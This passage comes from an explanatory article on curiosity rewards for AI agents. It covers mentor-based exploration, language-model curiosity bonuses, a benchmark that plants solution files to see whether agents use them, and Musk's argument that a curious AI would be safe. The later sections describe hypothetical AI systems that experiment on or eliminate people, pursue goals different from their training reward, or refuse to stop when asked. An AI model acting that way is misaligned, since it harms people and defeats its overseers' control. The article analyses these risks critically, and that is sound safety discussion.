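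Their remedy is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn about the world or the mentor by watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so the probability of handing over falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that, if Mentee discounts future reward steeply enough, it eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor would.

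Mentee was tested on a grid of 100 squares, some of which held permanent traps. Its mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. Real mentors seldom know where every trap is, so the test was easy in that respect.

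Mentee's guarantee is also much weaker than the one it replaces. It covers only matching the mentor, who may be mediocre, and not the agent's survival. Mentee might wrongly predict that an action the mentor never took would be rewarding, and destroy itself pursuing reward rather than knowledge. A mentor who could recognise every dangerous action might do better to let the agent act and step in when necessary. Cohen and colleagues doubt that this would be enough in complex environments, where a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar.

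### One answer or an endless display

A permanent choice can also leave an agent knowing less. Viteri and colleagues describe a machine with an alarm and a display that shows a digit. At the start, the agent can find out whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display then goes dark for good. The agent thinks the alarm is as likely to ring at some point as never to ring. If it does ring, it rings at the first opportunity with probability 1/2, at the second with probability 1/4, and so on. After the first step, the agent alternates between seeing the display and the alarm signal, and if it has kept the display, it can press buttons to change the digit.

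To compare what two agents learn, Viteri and colleagues ask whether each could use its own record to fake the other's convincingly. An agent that has asked about the alarm can fake a record of the display, because it knows the display's rule and can copy the alarm signals from its own record. An agent that kept the display cannot fake the answer about the alarm, because the alarm may still ring later, however long it has been silent. In the worst case, the agent can only guess, with a 50 per cent chance of being wrong. Asking is therefore strictly better exploration by this measure, yet the count bonus and the reward for surprise are both higher for keeping the display.

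The count bonus does so because it shrinks separately for each of the four possible observations. With the display dark, almost every observation is a zero, so the bonus for a zero soon becomes very small. Over 10,000 steps, an agent that asked collects a total bonus of at most 202, while one that kept the display and always pressed the button for the higher digit collects at least 278.

A reward for surprise favours the display partly because its colours are random. It also encourages the agent to remain ignorant about the alarm. An agent that did not ask assigns a probability of 1/4 to the first alarm signal being a ring, so its expected surprise is 0.811 bits, the same as for the first toss of the coin that is either fair or two-headed. An agent that asked either knows that the alarm will never ring and expects no surprise, or assigns a ring a probability of 1/2 and expects 1 bit. The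 average is 0.5 bits, so asking reduces the later surprise and therefore the later reward.

Empowerment rewards an agent for influence over what happens next. It is defined as the largest number of bits that the agent's choice of actions could convey through a later observation. Someone who can lay a coin on a table with either side up has 1 bit of empowerment over what the next person sees, while someone who can only toss it has none. Random noise therefore gives no reward, but a pointless display can if the agent controls it. This machine's buttons control the digit, which is worth 1 bit whenever the agent's last action affects the display. An agent that kept the display averages half a bit per step in the long run, while one that asked about the alarm gave up that control and averages none. Every policy that maximises average empowerment therefore keeps the display.

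Some rewards for changes of belief do better on the alarm machine but fail elsewhere. Another example has four yes-or-no facts, with all 16 combinations equally likely. One action reveals all four facts at once, while the other reveals only three, one at a time.

| Reward for each change of belief | Four facts at once | Three facts in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 bits | 3 bits |
| Squared changes in probability | 0.94 | 0.44 |
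| Absolute changes in probability | 1.88 | 3 |
| Squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities | 1.5 | 1.76 |

The third row shows why an agent might prefer to learn less. When it learns everything at once, the probability of the true combination rises by 15/16 and each of the other 15 falls by 1/16, for a total absolute change of 1.875. Learning a single fact doubles the probabilities of half the remaining combinations and reduces the rest to zero, a total change of 1, so learning three facts in stages gives a reward of 3. The reward for a single change of belief can never exceed 2, however much the agent learns from it. A cap on learning progress can similarly make slow learning more rewarding.

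Information gain avoids this because, on average, its total depends on what the agent knows at the end, not on how many steps it took to learn it. The same is true of squared changes in probability. Viteri and colleagues prove that the undiscounted total of either reward is always higher for strictly better exploration, provided that there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent initially gives each of them some probability.

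The alarm machine has infinitely many possible worlds, one for each time the alarm might ring. Information gain still favours asking if the agent has a deadline or gives later rewards less weight. After the first alarm signal, an agent that asked has gained 1.5 bits on average and one that kept the display has gained 0.811. Without a deadline or discounting, every policy earns the same 2 bits in the end, because an agent that only waits either hears the alarm or becomes ever more certain that it will not ring. Such an agent arguably knows enough, but it is still ignorant by the worst-case measure because a later alarm is always possible, even when the agent has good reason to think one extremely unlikely.

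Viteri and colleagues also construct a reward that is always higher for strictly better exploration, by scoring how well an agent's record could substitute for the records of others. However, no algorithm can calculate this score for every policy, even in an example with only two possible worlds. They tried simplified versions on 22 small sets of worlds, with plans three steps long. One version beat the reward for squared changes in probability in 18 sets and lost in two, but they designed the comparison after looking at these cases, and an earlier benchmark had produced no wins.

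The paper is a preprint from October 2026, and AI systems contributed to its proofs. Its theorems describe the best possible policies for agents that already know every way the world might work and how the display behaves. A trained agent starts without this knowledge and may never find the best policy for its reward. It could ask about the alarm by accident during training, or miss the answer because it got lost on the way. The agent must also choose between an answer and a display when it uses the machine, and nobody has measured how often real tasks require this choice.

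## Are language models curious?

A language model predicts text by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and it writes by drawing one of them. Two kinds of event can be surprising under these probabilities. The model may draw an improbable token, or it may run a program or open a file and get an improbable result. Only the result can teach the model something about the world, but a common kind of curiosity bonus for language models rewards unusual writing.

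### A bonus for unusual answers

Engineers often train models to reason by having them write several answers to a mathematics problem. A program checks the answers against the known solution, and training makes the correct ones more likely. This tends to narrow what the model tries. Suppose it solves a problem by a familiar method 30 per cent of the time and by an unusual one 1 per cent of the time. The unusual method turns up in only 8 per cent of groups of eight answers, so training mostly strengthens the familiar one. Researchers call a sharp fall in the entropy of the model's choices "entropy collapse".

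Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, added a bonus to counteract this. CDE stands for Curiosity-Driven Exploration, and its main version works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to a problem, and the checker rewards or penalises each one.
2. For each answer, the program averages the surprise of the tokens under the model's own probabilities. If every token had a probability of 0.5, the average is 1 bit, and if every token had 0.9, it is 0.15 bits.
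3. The program scales this average, caps it at a fixed fraction of the size of the ordinary reward, multiplies it by a weight and adds it to the reward.
4. Training makes answers more likely if their total is above the group's average, and less likely if it is below.
5. The weight falls as training goes on.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, the weight is 1, and the cap is half the size of the reward. A correct answer with a bonus of 0.1 scores 1.1, and a more unusual correct answer with a bonus of 0.4 scores 1.4. Wrong answers with the same bonuses score −0.9 and −0.6. Unusual correct answers therefore score highest and confident mistakes score lowest. The cap prevents any wrong answer from scoring higher than a correct one.

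The cap protects less than it seems to, because the training method also divides each answer's distance from the group's average by the group's spread. If a group contains only two answers, both correct, with totals of 1.1 and 1.4, this division makes the small difference between them count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer would without a bonus. Unless the engineers skip such groups, training then strongly discourages a correct answer for being familiar. This may be one reason the weight has to fall.

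Dai and colleagues tested the method on a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, using four sets of mathematics problems, including competition problems. The model averaged 50.6 per cent with the bonus and 48.2 per cent after the same training without it. When they kept the bonus's weight constant, the average stayed at 48.2 per cent. The best schedule kept the bonus strong early and then cut it abruptly. The chance of solving a problem from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination at least once in 16 attempts rose from 41.9 to 48.5 per cent, which suggests that the model did keep a wider range of methods.

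These gains are modest and somewhat uncertain. The examination has only 30 problems a year, so an average gain of about 2.5 points on it is less than one extra problem solved. The 50.6 also comes from the best of four schedules that the team compared on the same tests.

A clearer benefit of the bonus was that the model stayed more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. Under ordinary training, this difference was present at first but disappeared.

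The bonus still has a version of the noisy TV problem. A model that chose at random between two equally good synonyms would get 1 bit for each choice without learning anything, like an agent pressing a button that tosses a coin. The cap, the falling weight and the reward for correct answers limit this, but the bonus doesn't distinguish a new method from new wording.

### Counting and disagreement

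Dai and colleagues tried to reward new methods by counting how often a model had used a line of reasoning. They turned each answer into a list of numbers, sorted the lists into cells and counted the answers in each cell. Most answers landed in the same cell or neighbouring ones, so the counts hardly distinguished them. As with images, counting works only if the program sorts by the differences that matter.

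Dai and colleagues had more success when they trained several estimators to predict the reward an unfinished answer would eventually earn. Each estimator trained on a different random part of the data, and the program added a bonus where their predictions differed. Using sixteen estimators raised the average score from 46.5 to 48.6 per cent, while using two had almost no effect. Dai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the difference between predictions approximates a pseudo-count bonus. The average difference also fell during training, as a count-based bonus should.

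Dai and colleagues mention two methods from 2025 in which other teams added a separate network to measure novelty. For models trained on human preferences, Bai and colleagues use a module that estimates counts by predicting coin flips. Gao and colleagues adapt the idea of training one network to copy a random one. Both methods depend on how well a list of numbers can represent a long chain of reasoning, and the simple counts failed because their lists did this poorly.

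### Rewarding a change of belief

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) rewards a search for finding results that change a language model's beliefs about real data. The system receives a dataset but no research question. The model, GPT-4o in the experiments, proposes a hypothesis, plans a statistical test, writes the code and interprets the result.

To measure belief, the program asks the model several times whether the hypothesis is true, first without the result and then with it. It turns the first set of answers, plus one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no", into a probability distribution, then updates the distribution with the second set. If the model answers yes eight times out of ten without the result and once out of ten with it, the average belief falls from 9/12, or 0.75, to 10/22, or 0.45. With three yes answers in the second set, the average would fall to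 12/22, or 0.55.

The search gets a reward of 1 if the average crosses 0.5 and nothing otherwise, so in this example one yes earns the reward and three do not. The size of the change, which the team measures as information gain, does not affect the reward once the belief has crossed 0.5.

AutoDiscovery arranges the hypotheses in a tree, where each new hypothesis builds on earlier results along its branch. To decide which branch to extend, it adds the branch's average reward for changed beliefs to an ordinary count-based bonus, which shrinks the more often the program has visited the branch.

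With 500 hypotheses for each of 21 datasets, AutoDiscovery found 5 to 29 per cent more surprising results than other search methods, and it did best on 17 datasets. People with advanced degrees in science or engineering found 67 per cent of its findings surprising, compared with 11 per cent when the search instead relied on asking the model directly whether a finding was surprising. When the model was asked whether findings were interesting or useful, people found 15 and 21 per cent surprising, respectively. However, they rated the findings from all four searches about equally interesting and useful.

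Reviewers judged about 98 per cent of a sample of the tests valid and correctly programmed, but this does not show that the findings would hold in new data. If 500 hypotheses were all false, about 25 would still pass a test at the usual 5 per cent threshold, and a search for surprises would favour these flukes. A small dataset can also fail to support a true hypothesis. This could matter a good deal, because more of the surprises involved the model giving up a hypothesis than accepting one.

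AutoDiscovery also differs from an observer of the coin that is either fair or two-headed, who gains nothing from learning the same thing twice. It prompts the model for its initial belief without showing it earlier results, so a reworded version of an old discovery can earn the reward again. It removes duplicates only after the search has ended.

### Rules for a small world

Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025) built *WorldLLM*, a system that does retain its discoveries. It explores a text game in which water makes seeds grow, a small baby herbivore needs one grown plant to become an adult, and a big one needs two. One language model predicts the result of each action, using a list of rules in its prompt. A second proposes changes to the rules. A separate small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses the actions.

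In each of 400 rounds, the program gathered 150 results and tried several revisions of the rules. It kept revisions that made the results more probable, and occasionally kept one that made them less probable, to avoid getting stuck. The language models' weights never changed.

Levy and colleagues compared three rewards for the network that chose actions. The first was surprise. The other two were forms of absolute learning progress, which counts predictions getting worse as well as getting better. One measured progress on each result separately, and the other averaged it over six hand-defined kinds of action. The table shows how often the true result was among the model's three most probable predictions at the end.

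| Action | No rules | Surprise | Progress on each result | Progress averaged by kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving to an object | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Picking up one object | 100% | 67% | 20% | 71% |
| Holding two objects | 0% | 34% | 0% | 34% |
| Growing a plant | 0% | 74% | 3% | 40% |
| Growing a small herbivore | 0% | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Growing a big herbivore | 0% | 29% | 0% | 8% |

Surprise did best overall, for two reasons specific to this game. Each action has a fixed result, so there is no noise to distract the agent. The more complicated actions also have longer descriptions, which are harder to predict, so surprise led the agent towards them. Levy and colleagues don't expect surprise to match complexity so conveniently in richer worlds. Progress on each result was too noisy a measure, and the agent rewarded for it mostly just moved around.

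The rules improved most predictions but worsened those about picking up one object. The rules often contained examples instead of general principles. When the team changed the game's wording, the accuracy of predictions about growing things fell to zero with every set of rules. A model whose weights the team had trained on the same experience predicted everything correctly in the original game and still predicted 67 per cent of the results for big herbivores with the new wording. Writing down theories therefore didn't produce the general understanding the team had hoped for.

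### Sampling and investigating

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Jürgen Schmidhuber (2026), argue that current language-model agents explore by chance rather than by investigating. In their example of research on a new material, one agent generates varied hypotheses, tests them in any order and adds the failures to its prompt. A curious agent would instead predict what each experiment would show under competing hypotheses, run the most informative one, revise the hypotheses and use them to choose the next experiment.

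They set out four commitments that an agent must meet to count as curious, with a behavioural test for each.

| Commitment | What the agent must do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions | Experimenters score its predictions against what happens |
| Update from interaction | Improve those predictions during a task because of what it observes | Its errors on new cases fall more than those of an agent denied the observations |
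| Act to learn | Choose actions partly for how much they should improve its predictions | It prefers the more informative of two equally useful actions, but not after experimenters remove its intrinsic reward |
| Retain the improvement | Keep what it has learned beyond its context window, the text it can process at once | Its predictions survive clearing the window, but not clearing its lasting memory too |

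A fifth commitment applies to open-ended inquiry, where the agent must also decide for itself what is worth predicting.

The test of whether an agent acts to learn resembles the experiments in which monkeys chose between targets that gave equal amounts of water. An experimenter could let an agent choose between one toss of a coin known to be fair and one toss of a coin that may be two-headed, with no prize for either. The unknown coin offers 0.311 bits of expected information gain and the fair coin offers none, so a curious agent should choose the unknown coin. An agent that maximized expected surprise would choose the fair coin, which offers 1 bit of expected surprise compared with 0.811 bits for the unknown coin.

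This test requires removing an intrinsic reward, which nobody can do without knowing where it is, although Amayuelas and colleagues say that their tests work without looking inside an agent. If a language model has no such reward written into it, experimenters can observe a preference for informative actions but may not be able to complete the test. The paper reports no results from any of the tests.

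CDE fails the first commitment because its main bonus depends on the model's own words. Agents that store notes on past failures fail the third if they don't choose actions for what those actions will reveal. Amayuelas and colleagues judge that WorldLLM meets all four commitments and present AutoDiscovery as another example of the loop from prediction to action. Their claim therefore describes most current agents, not a limit on what language models can do. They are probably too generous to AutoDiscovery, because its measure of initial belief ignores everything the search has found.

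The definition also excludes some behaviour that psychologists would call curious, because it covers only curiosity that aims at better predictions. In the Lausanne maze, a reward for novelty explained people's choices better than a reward for information gain. An agent that sought out rare pictures for their novelty, without expecting to learn from them, would fail the third commitment.

### Can a fixed model learn?

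One reply is that language models already learn from what they read during a task. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may satisfy the first two commitments, but object that the weights stay fixed and the improvement disappears when the text leaves the context window.

The objection about fixed weights is weak because learning requires predictions to change with evidence, and they can do so under a fixed rule. The observer of our coin always follows the same rule, yet after one head the predicted probability of another rises from 0.75 to 0.83. The objection about choosing actions is stronger, because good predictions don't make an agent look for evidence. But Elmoznino and colleagues trained agents to choose informative measurements using a predictor whose weights were fixed, so such a predictor can be combined with a search for evidence, at least when measuring something does not change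 it.

Retention seems less essential to curiosity, since someone with severe amnesia can still want to know what is in a box. Remembering the answer does make curiosity more useful, and a research agent certainly needs to remember what it learns.

Another reply is that reinforcement learning does change the weights. Amayuelas and colleagues answer that these updates usually happen between tasks, too late to affect what the agent investigates now. The updates do come too late to teach the agent about its present task, but earlier training could still instil a general habit of investigating, which the agent then applies to new tasks. Animals presumably owe their curiosity to evolution, which also took place before any individual rat was put in a test chamber.

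The third reply is that agents with tools already interact with the world by opening files, running commands and reading the results. Amayuelas and colleagues answer that interaction is not enough and cite evidence that agents often fail to act on what they find.

### Ignoring the answer

That evidence comes from *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer et al., 2026), which placed complete solutions where agents would come across them. In Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified, two sets of programming and computer tasks, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents handle everyday jobs such as sending messages, it was a command described as returning the complete solution. The table shows the share of runs in which two models saw the solution, and the share in which they opened, ran or otherwise used it.

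| Tasks | gpt-oss-120b: saw it | gpt-oss-120b: used it | GLM-4.7: saw it | GLM-4.7: used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2% | 37.1% | 78.6% | 49.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 98.2% | 17.4% | 53.4% | 5.9% |
| AppWorld | 97.5% | 0.5% | 100% | 0.3% |

Engländer and colleagues had a language model check whether agents that saw a solution but did not use it wrote anything suggesting they suspected a trap. It found no such case. In SWE-Bench Verified, more than 96 per cent of these agents never mentioned the solution, though their written reasoning may not show everything that influenced them. Even when the file was called "SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md", gpt-oss-120b used the solution in only 7 per cent of runs.

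The agents could use the solution when something drew their attention to it. On Terminal-Bench, a message asking gpt-oss-120b to reflect when it first saw the file raised its use of the file from 37 to 53 per cent of runs, and an instruction to run the file raised it to 95 per cent. Use also rose with more reasoning, from 11 per cent of runs at the model's lowest reasoning setting to 28 per cent at the middle one and 37 per cent at the highest.

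Engländer and colleagues say the agents lack environmental curiosity, but their test does not isolate an intrinsic reward. A solution helps an agent finish its task, so even an agent that cared only about finishing should read it. Reading it would therefore not show that the agent wanted information for its own sake, though ignoring it does show poor use of information. The team also did not measure predictions, so the results support the reply about tools only indirectly.

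The results also vary too much to support a general conclusion. On Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 used the file in about 63 per cent of the runs in which it saw the file. Stronger models than these were available by late 2026, and the effect of extra reasoning suggests that they might do better, although extra reasoning made almost no difference in AppWorld.

Training on a narrow set of tasks seems to make the problem worse. A model trained on AppWorld solved more AppWorld tasks on the first attempt than one trained on a broader mixture (44 against 35 per cent). But it used the planted solution less often, and it solved slightly fewer tasks over ten attempts (about 66 against 69 per cent). CDE tries to prevent this same narrowing.

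However, agents' use of what they find does not always rise with their scores. Prompts that told agents to investigate every file raised both their use of the solutions and their scores on the original tasks. Giving agents a tool for editing files raised their scores but made them less likely to use a solution they had seen. The team also tried three ways of training agents to notice the unexpected, including removing files halfway through a task and putting them back later, but none increased how often agents used the solutions.

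## Would a powerful AI that valued curiosity be safe?

In July 2023 Elon Musk proposed curiosity as a way to make powerful AI safe. He had just founded an AI company, xAI, and said it would build a general AI "with the overarching purpose of just trying to understand the universe", as Fortune (2023) reported. Scott Alexander (2023), in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, quotes his reasoning. A "maximally curious" AI would be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", much as Earth is more interesting than Mars. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

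1. A developer can make an AI that values understanding the universe above everything else.
2. Such an AI will find a universe with people in it more interesting than one without them.
3. It will preserve what it finds interesting.
4. It will therefore preserve humanity.

Musk preferred making an AI curious to programming it with morality, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that teaching an AI to be good would teach it how to be the opposite. Alexander found little evidence of this. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard not to praise Hitler, and it refused when Alexander tried to get it to. If training did tend to produce opposites, an AI trained to be curious could just as easily come to prefer dull things like moon dust to interesting ones like cities.

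SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, acquired xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's investor filing, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes the company's AI model, Grok, as "truth-seeking", which it defines as pursuing what is objectively true, grounded in evidence and logic. This definition covers how Grok should form its beliefs, not how it should treat people. SpaceXAI's web page *Understand the Universe* gives the aim as advancing human comprehension, which is a different goal from the one in Musk's argument. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, points out that understanding the universe requires humans to exist only if humans have to be the ones who understand it.

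Musk was still making the original argument in October 2026, when he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that a curious AI would want to support humanity to see what it turned into, according to the Chinese translation in TMTPost's *马斯克最新访谈*. He also suggested that rival companies test each other's new models for a week before release, so he doesn't rely on curiosity alone.

### More interesting than what?

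People are surely more interesting than the rocks on Mars, but an AI that wanted to learn as much as possible would compare letting people live freely with every other use of the same matter and energy. Suppose it could learn 100 units of knowledge a century from people living freely, 1 unit from bare rock, and 150 from people in controlled experiments. It would then choose the experiments.

Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually come to harm. An AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and use the other half as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then run simulations that need little compute. It could also lose interest in people. Alexander notes that scientists have built colonies of contented rats, learned what happened, and gone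 back to testing how long rats struggle before they drown. An agent rewarded for information gain would move on in the same way once it had little left to learn from people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue more generally, in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of superintelligence, that an AI whose highest value was truth would be deadly. Their reason is that keeping people free, healthy and happy is a poor way to turn resources into truths. This is a judgement they can't prove, because nobody can calculate the best way to produce truths. But Musk would be wrong if even one of the plans open to a very capable AI were a better way to produce them.

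The AI's behavior would also depend on what it finds interesting. Alexander imagines that the least predictable thing about people is how their fingerprints form, in which case the AI might grow a trillion fingers in vats. He also suspects that, for most formal definitions of curiosity, some dull thing would satisfy the definition better than people do. The rewards that engineers have tried on simple agents suggest what some of these dull things might be.

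| What the AI values | What might serve it better than free, happy people |
|---|---|
| Surprise | Random noise |
| Novelty | New kinds of creature, each replaced before it becomes familiar |
| Information gain | Experiments on people, then other subjects |
| Accurate prediction | A simpler world with less in it to predict |

Mowshowitz gives an example of the last row. If an AI wants to know where humanity will go, the easiest answer to confirm is that it will go nowhere. Someone therefore has to decide which kinds of knowledge matter, and this brings back the question Musk had hoped to avoid, of whose values to use.

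### The case for keeping people

Musk gave his best defence of the idea that a curious AI would be safe in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that an AI would gain very few extra robots or solar cells by eliminating humanity, and would lose the information humanity contains and the chance to see how humanity develops. He is right that keeping people would take few resources. Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that could collect the rest would give up almost no energy by leaving Earth alone.

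A stronger version of the defence is that extinction is irreversible, so an AI that might have new questions about people later has a reason to keep them. People may also be hard to replace. A scan would record someone as they were on one day, but history depends on billions of people reacting to one another and to chance. The only way to find out what a civilisation will do may be to let it continue. An AI that wanted to know this might avoid interfering, as a biologist watching wild animals does.

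However, the harder people are to simulate, the more an AI would need real ones for its experiments. Watching people shows how they behave in the conditions that happen to arise, but to learn what causes their behavior, the AI would have to change those conditions. Some of the most informative changes would be terrible for the people involved. The alternative to humanity also wouldn't have to be dull. Musk assumes that the extra robots would be identical, but Patel suggested that an AI could make a million varieties, and Mowshowitz makes the same point.

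Even if the defence succeeds, it shows only that some people would survive. Patel pointed out that humans are interested in the universe but are not helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk answered that humans could have exterminated chimpanzees but have given them protected areas instead. He accepts that people would not control something vastly more intelligent than they are, and he told Isaacson that it probably wouldn't care about us. An AI that kept humans in a kind of nature reserve might not end disease or war, because doing so would change what it was watching. The comparison also overstates the role of curiosity, because people protect chimpanzees largely out of sympathy and concern for nature. Scientists used chimpanzees in laboratory experiments partly out of curiosity.

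### A reward for curiosity is not yet a curious goal

The argument so far depends on a developer being able to make an AI value understanding. A developer can write a reward for information gain, but that reward is a signal that changes the AI during training, and the trained AI does not necessarily pursue it. The AI has whatever habits and aims earned a high reward in training, and quite different aims can earn the same reward.

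Suppose a programmer trains an agent to choose between boxes by rewarding it for information gain. In every training room, the object it can learn from, such as a coin that may be two-headed, happens to be in a red box. The agent might learn to open boxes that will teach it something, or it might just learn to open red boxes. Either way it earns full reward, and no test in those rooms can show which rule it learned. The two rules lead to different choices only when someone puts the coin in a box of another color.

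Alexander describes the same problem on a larger scale. An AI rewarded for acting curious might pass every test of curiosity by uncovering lost Mayan cities in Guatemala and sending probes to the moons of Neptune. Its actual aim might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it could achieve this by destroying the solar system, because it would know everything about an empty one. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children would complicate matters.

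Conversely, a curiosity reward used in training can leave no curiosity in the final agent. For example, after training Never Give Up to play Atari games, its engineers could use the policy that gave curiosity zero weight.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard Grok as a real example of how hard it is to give an AI an exact aim. In 2025 its developers instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk later described it as too eager to please and be manipulated. This is only indirect evidence about curiosity, because the developers had changed Grok's written instructions rather than rewarding it for learning. But it does show that an AI told to follow the evidence can behave in a very different way.

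Alexander accepts that every developer faces this difficulty, but he thinks Musk's plan makes it worse in some respects. Developers can practise making AI follow orders while it is still weak, because obedient AI is useful in an office, but it isn't clear what office work a maximally curious AI would do. Mistakes would also be harder to correct. An owner can tell an obedient AI to be curious and later tell it to stop, whereas an AI that values curiosity above everything else has no reason to stop when asked. Obedience has this advantage only if someone can train an AI to obey reliably, which is also an unsolved problem.

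When Patel pressed him on why an AI trained to seek truth in physics should care about people, Musk answered that he was talking about probabilities, not certainties, and that trying was better than not trying. He also wants tools that trace an AI's mistakes and deceptions to their origins in its training. Such tools could help with any goal, so they aren't a reason to choose curiosity over the alternatives.

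Musk also argues that AI will increasingly learn by testing its designs against reality, which it cannot fool. But Patel pointed out that an AI could be right about physics and still lie to people about what it had done. He also cited scientists who made real discoveries while working for the Nazis or the Soviet Union. Musk replied that they were stuck in a system they didn't necessarily believe in. That may excuse some of them, but it also supports Patel's point, because being truthful about physics did not determine what they helped to build.

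### Agents that want only knowledge

Theorists can set the training problem aside by studying an ideal agent whose goal they write down exactly. In 2011 the computer scientist Laurent Orseau defined a knowledge-seeking agent. It has unlimited computing power, begins by treating every world that a computer could simulate as possible, and gets no reward for food, points or praise. His first version, designed for worlds without randomness, chooses its actions to make its observations as improbable as possible under its initial beliefs. This is a sensible way to learn in such worlds, because an observation can surprise the agent only if it doesn't yet know which world it is in. In a random world, the same agent would toss a fair coin forever, like other agents rewarded for surprise.

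In 2013 Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter extended the idea to random worlds by having the agent maximise information gain instead. Such an agent loses interest in our coin, which is either fair or two-headed, after the first tail. It also soon loses interest in random noise, because once it has recognised the noise as random, more noise doesn't change its beliefs about what kind of world it is in.

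Mark Ring and Orseau had also asked whether an intelligent agent would choose to deceive itself. They imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its observations before they reach it. An agent that wants to observe a high reward will set the box to show one permanently, but Ring and Orseau argued that a knowledge-seeking agent would not.

Suppose the box can make the agent see tails however the coin lands. An agent rewarded for seeing tails would use it every time. A knowledge-seeking agent that set the box to tails could already predict what it would see, so it would gain 0 bits, whereas watching a real first toss would gain it 0.311 bits on average. It might try the box to find out how it works, but would then have no reason to use it again. If the box showed random digits instead, the 2011 agent might keep using it, but the 2013 agent would soon stop.

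A curious AI of this kind would therefore be less likely to retreat into a fantasy, but it could still harm people. It would value information from a painful experiment the same as an equal amount from passive observation, and because it would not accept false observations, it would have to keep acting on the real world to get true ones. It may also take irreversible risks, since Cohen and colleagues showed that some agents that explore to gain information end up destroyed or incapacitated.

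### Must a capable mind be curious?

Others are optimistic because they think any capable AI will be curious, since a mind that isn't curious cannot learn. In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares replies that "curiosity" can mean either a drive that evolution gave people, which they enjoy and value for its own sake, or a set of behaviours that help a mind work out how the world functions. A capable AI needs the behaviours, such as noticing surprises and looking for explanations, but it does not follow that it needs the drive or will value discovery for its own sake.

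Soares explains survival the same way. A robot sent to fetch coffee has to avoid being hit by a truck, but it doesn't need to fear death to do so. It only has to work out that it can't deliver the coffee if it has been run over.

The useful part of curiosity is usually called the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do if it finds something out before it acts. Suppose someone offers 100 euros for correctly naming our coin as fair or two-headed. Without a toss, either guess is right half the time, so the offer is worth 50 euros. Now suppose the observer can see one toss before guessing. The coin lands heads with probability 0.75, and "two-headed" is then right with probability 2/3. It lands tails with probability 0.25, and "fair" is then certainly right. The chance of winning is 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.75, so the offer is now worth 75 euros, and the observer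 should pay up to 25 euros to see the toss.

If there is no prize and nothing else depends on which coin it is, seeing the toss is worth nothing to an agent that values information only as a means, so it would not look. An agent rewarded for information gain would still want to look, because the toss provides 0.311 bits with or without a prize.

One objection is that people often discover useful things by investigating for no particular reason. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of someone who digs up an odd patch of ground and finds treasure. They answer that a mind could notice how often such searches have been useful and adopt a policy, such as always investigating a strange squawking in the bathroom but investigating discoloured ground only when that takes little effort. They also doubt that human curiosity is well directed. People were long satisfied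 with the idea that an angry Thor threw lightning, while students today are often bored by the far more useful mathematical explanation.

They treat boredom similarly. An AI without it could still avoid endlessly repeating itself, by calculating when trying something new was worthwhile. They imagine an AI that cares only about eating tasty cheesecake. It might use up a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then make the best one forever. It would know that a human would find this boring, but it wouldn't care. An AI interested in people only as a means would likewise stop studying them once it expected to learn nothing more that it could use.

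Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would most likely make this sort of calculation, but they don't consider it certain. They accept that training may mix useful strategies into an AI's final aims, as evolution did in humans. An AI that began with a drive to explore might also replace it with something more efficient, though presumably only if it cared more about its other goals than about exploring.

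One reply to Soares's essay argues that curiosity drives will appear by default, because they help a system improve while it is still too weak to plan. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn somewhat like the brain, similarly expects programmers to write a curiosity term into such an AI's reward function, because it could not learn well in a complicated world without one. He considers this a risk rather than a safeguard, since the AI might satisfy its curiosity at the expense of things people value. He also thinks programmers might be able to remove the term later, once the AI was intelligent enough to judge when exploring was useful.

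Another reply to Soares takes the opposite view, that animals need curiosity because of limits that machines don't share. An animal has one short life and cannot copy others' knowledge directly into its brain. A large group of robots could pool everything they experienced. Each robot could persist in acting as though one particular theory of the world were true, even if this destroyed it. The group would learn from the results and explore very well without any of its robots being curious.

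Experiments with existing systems fit Byrnes's view for weak learners and Soares's for stronger ones, though none tested anything like a superintelligence. Adding a bonus more than tripled an agent's score in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but Go-Explore did even better by keeping an archive of places to return to. Language-model agents can carry out long programming tasks and still ignore a file that contains the answer. More curiosity might help them, but they have become quite capable without it.

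### One value among several

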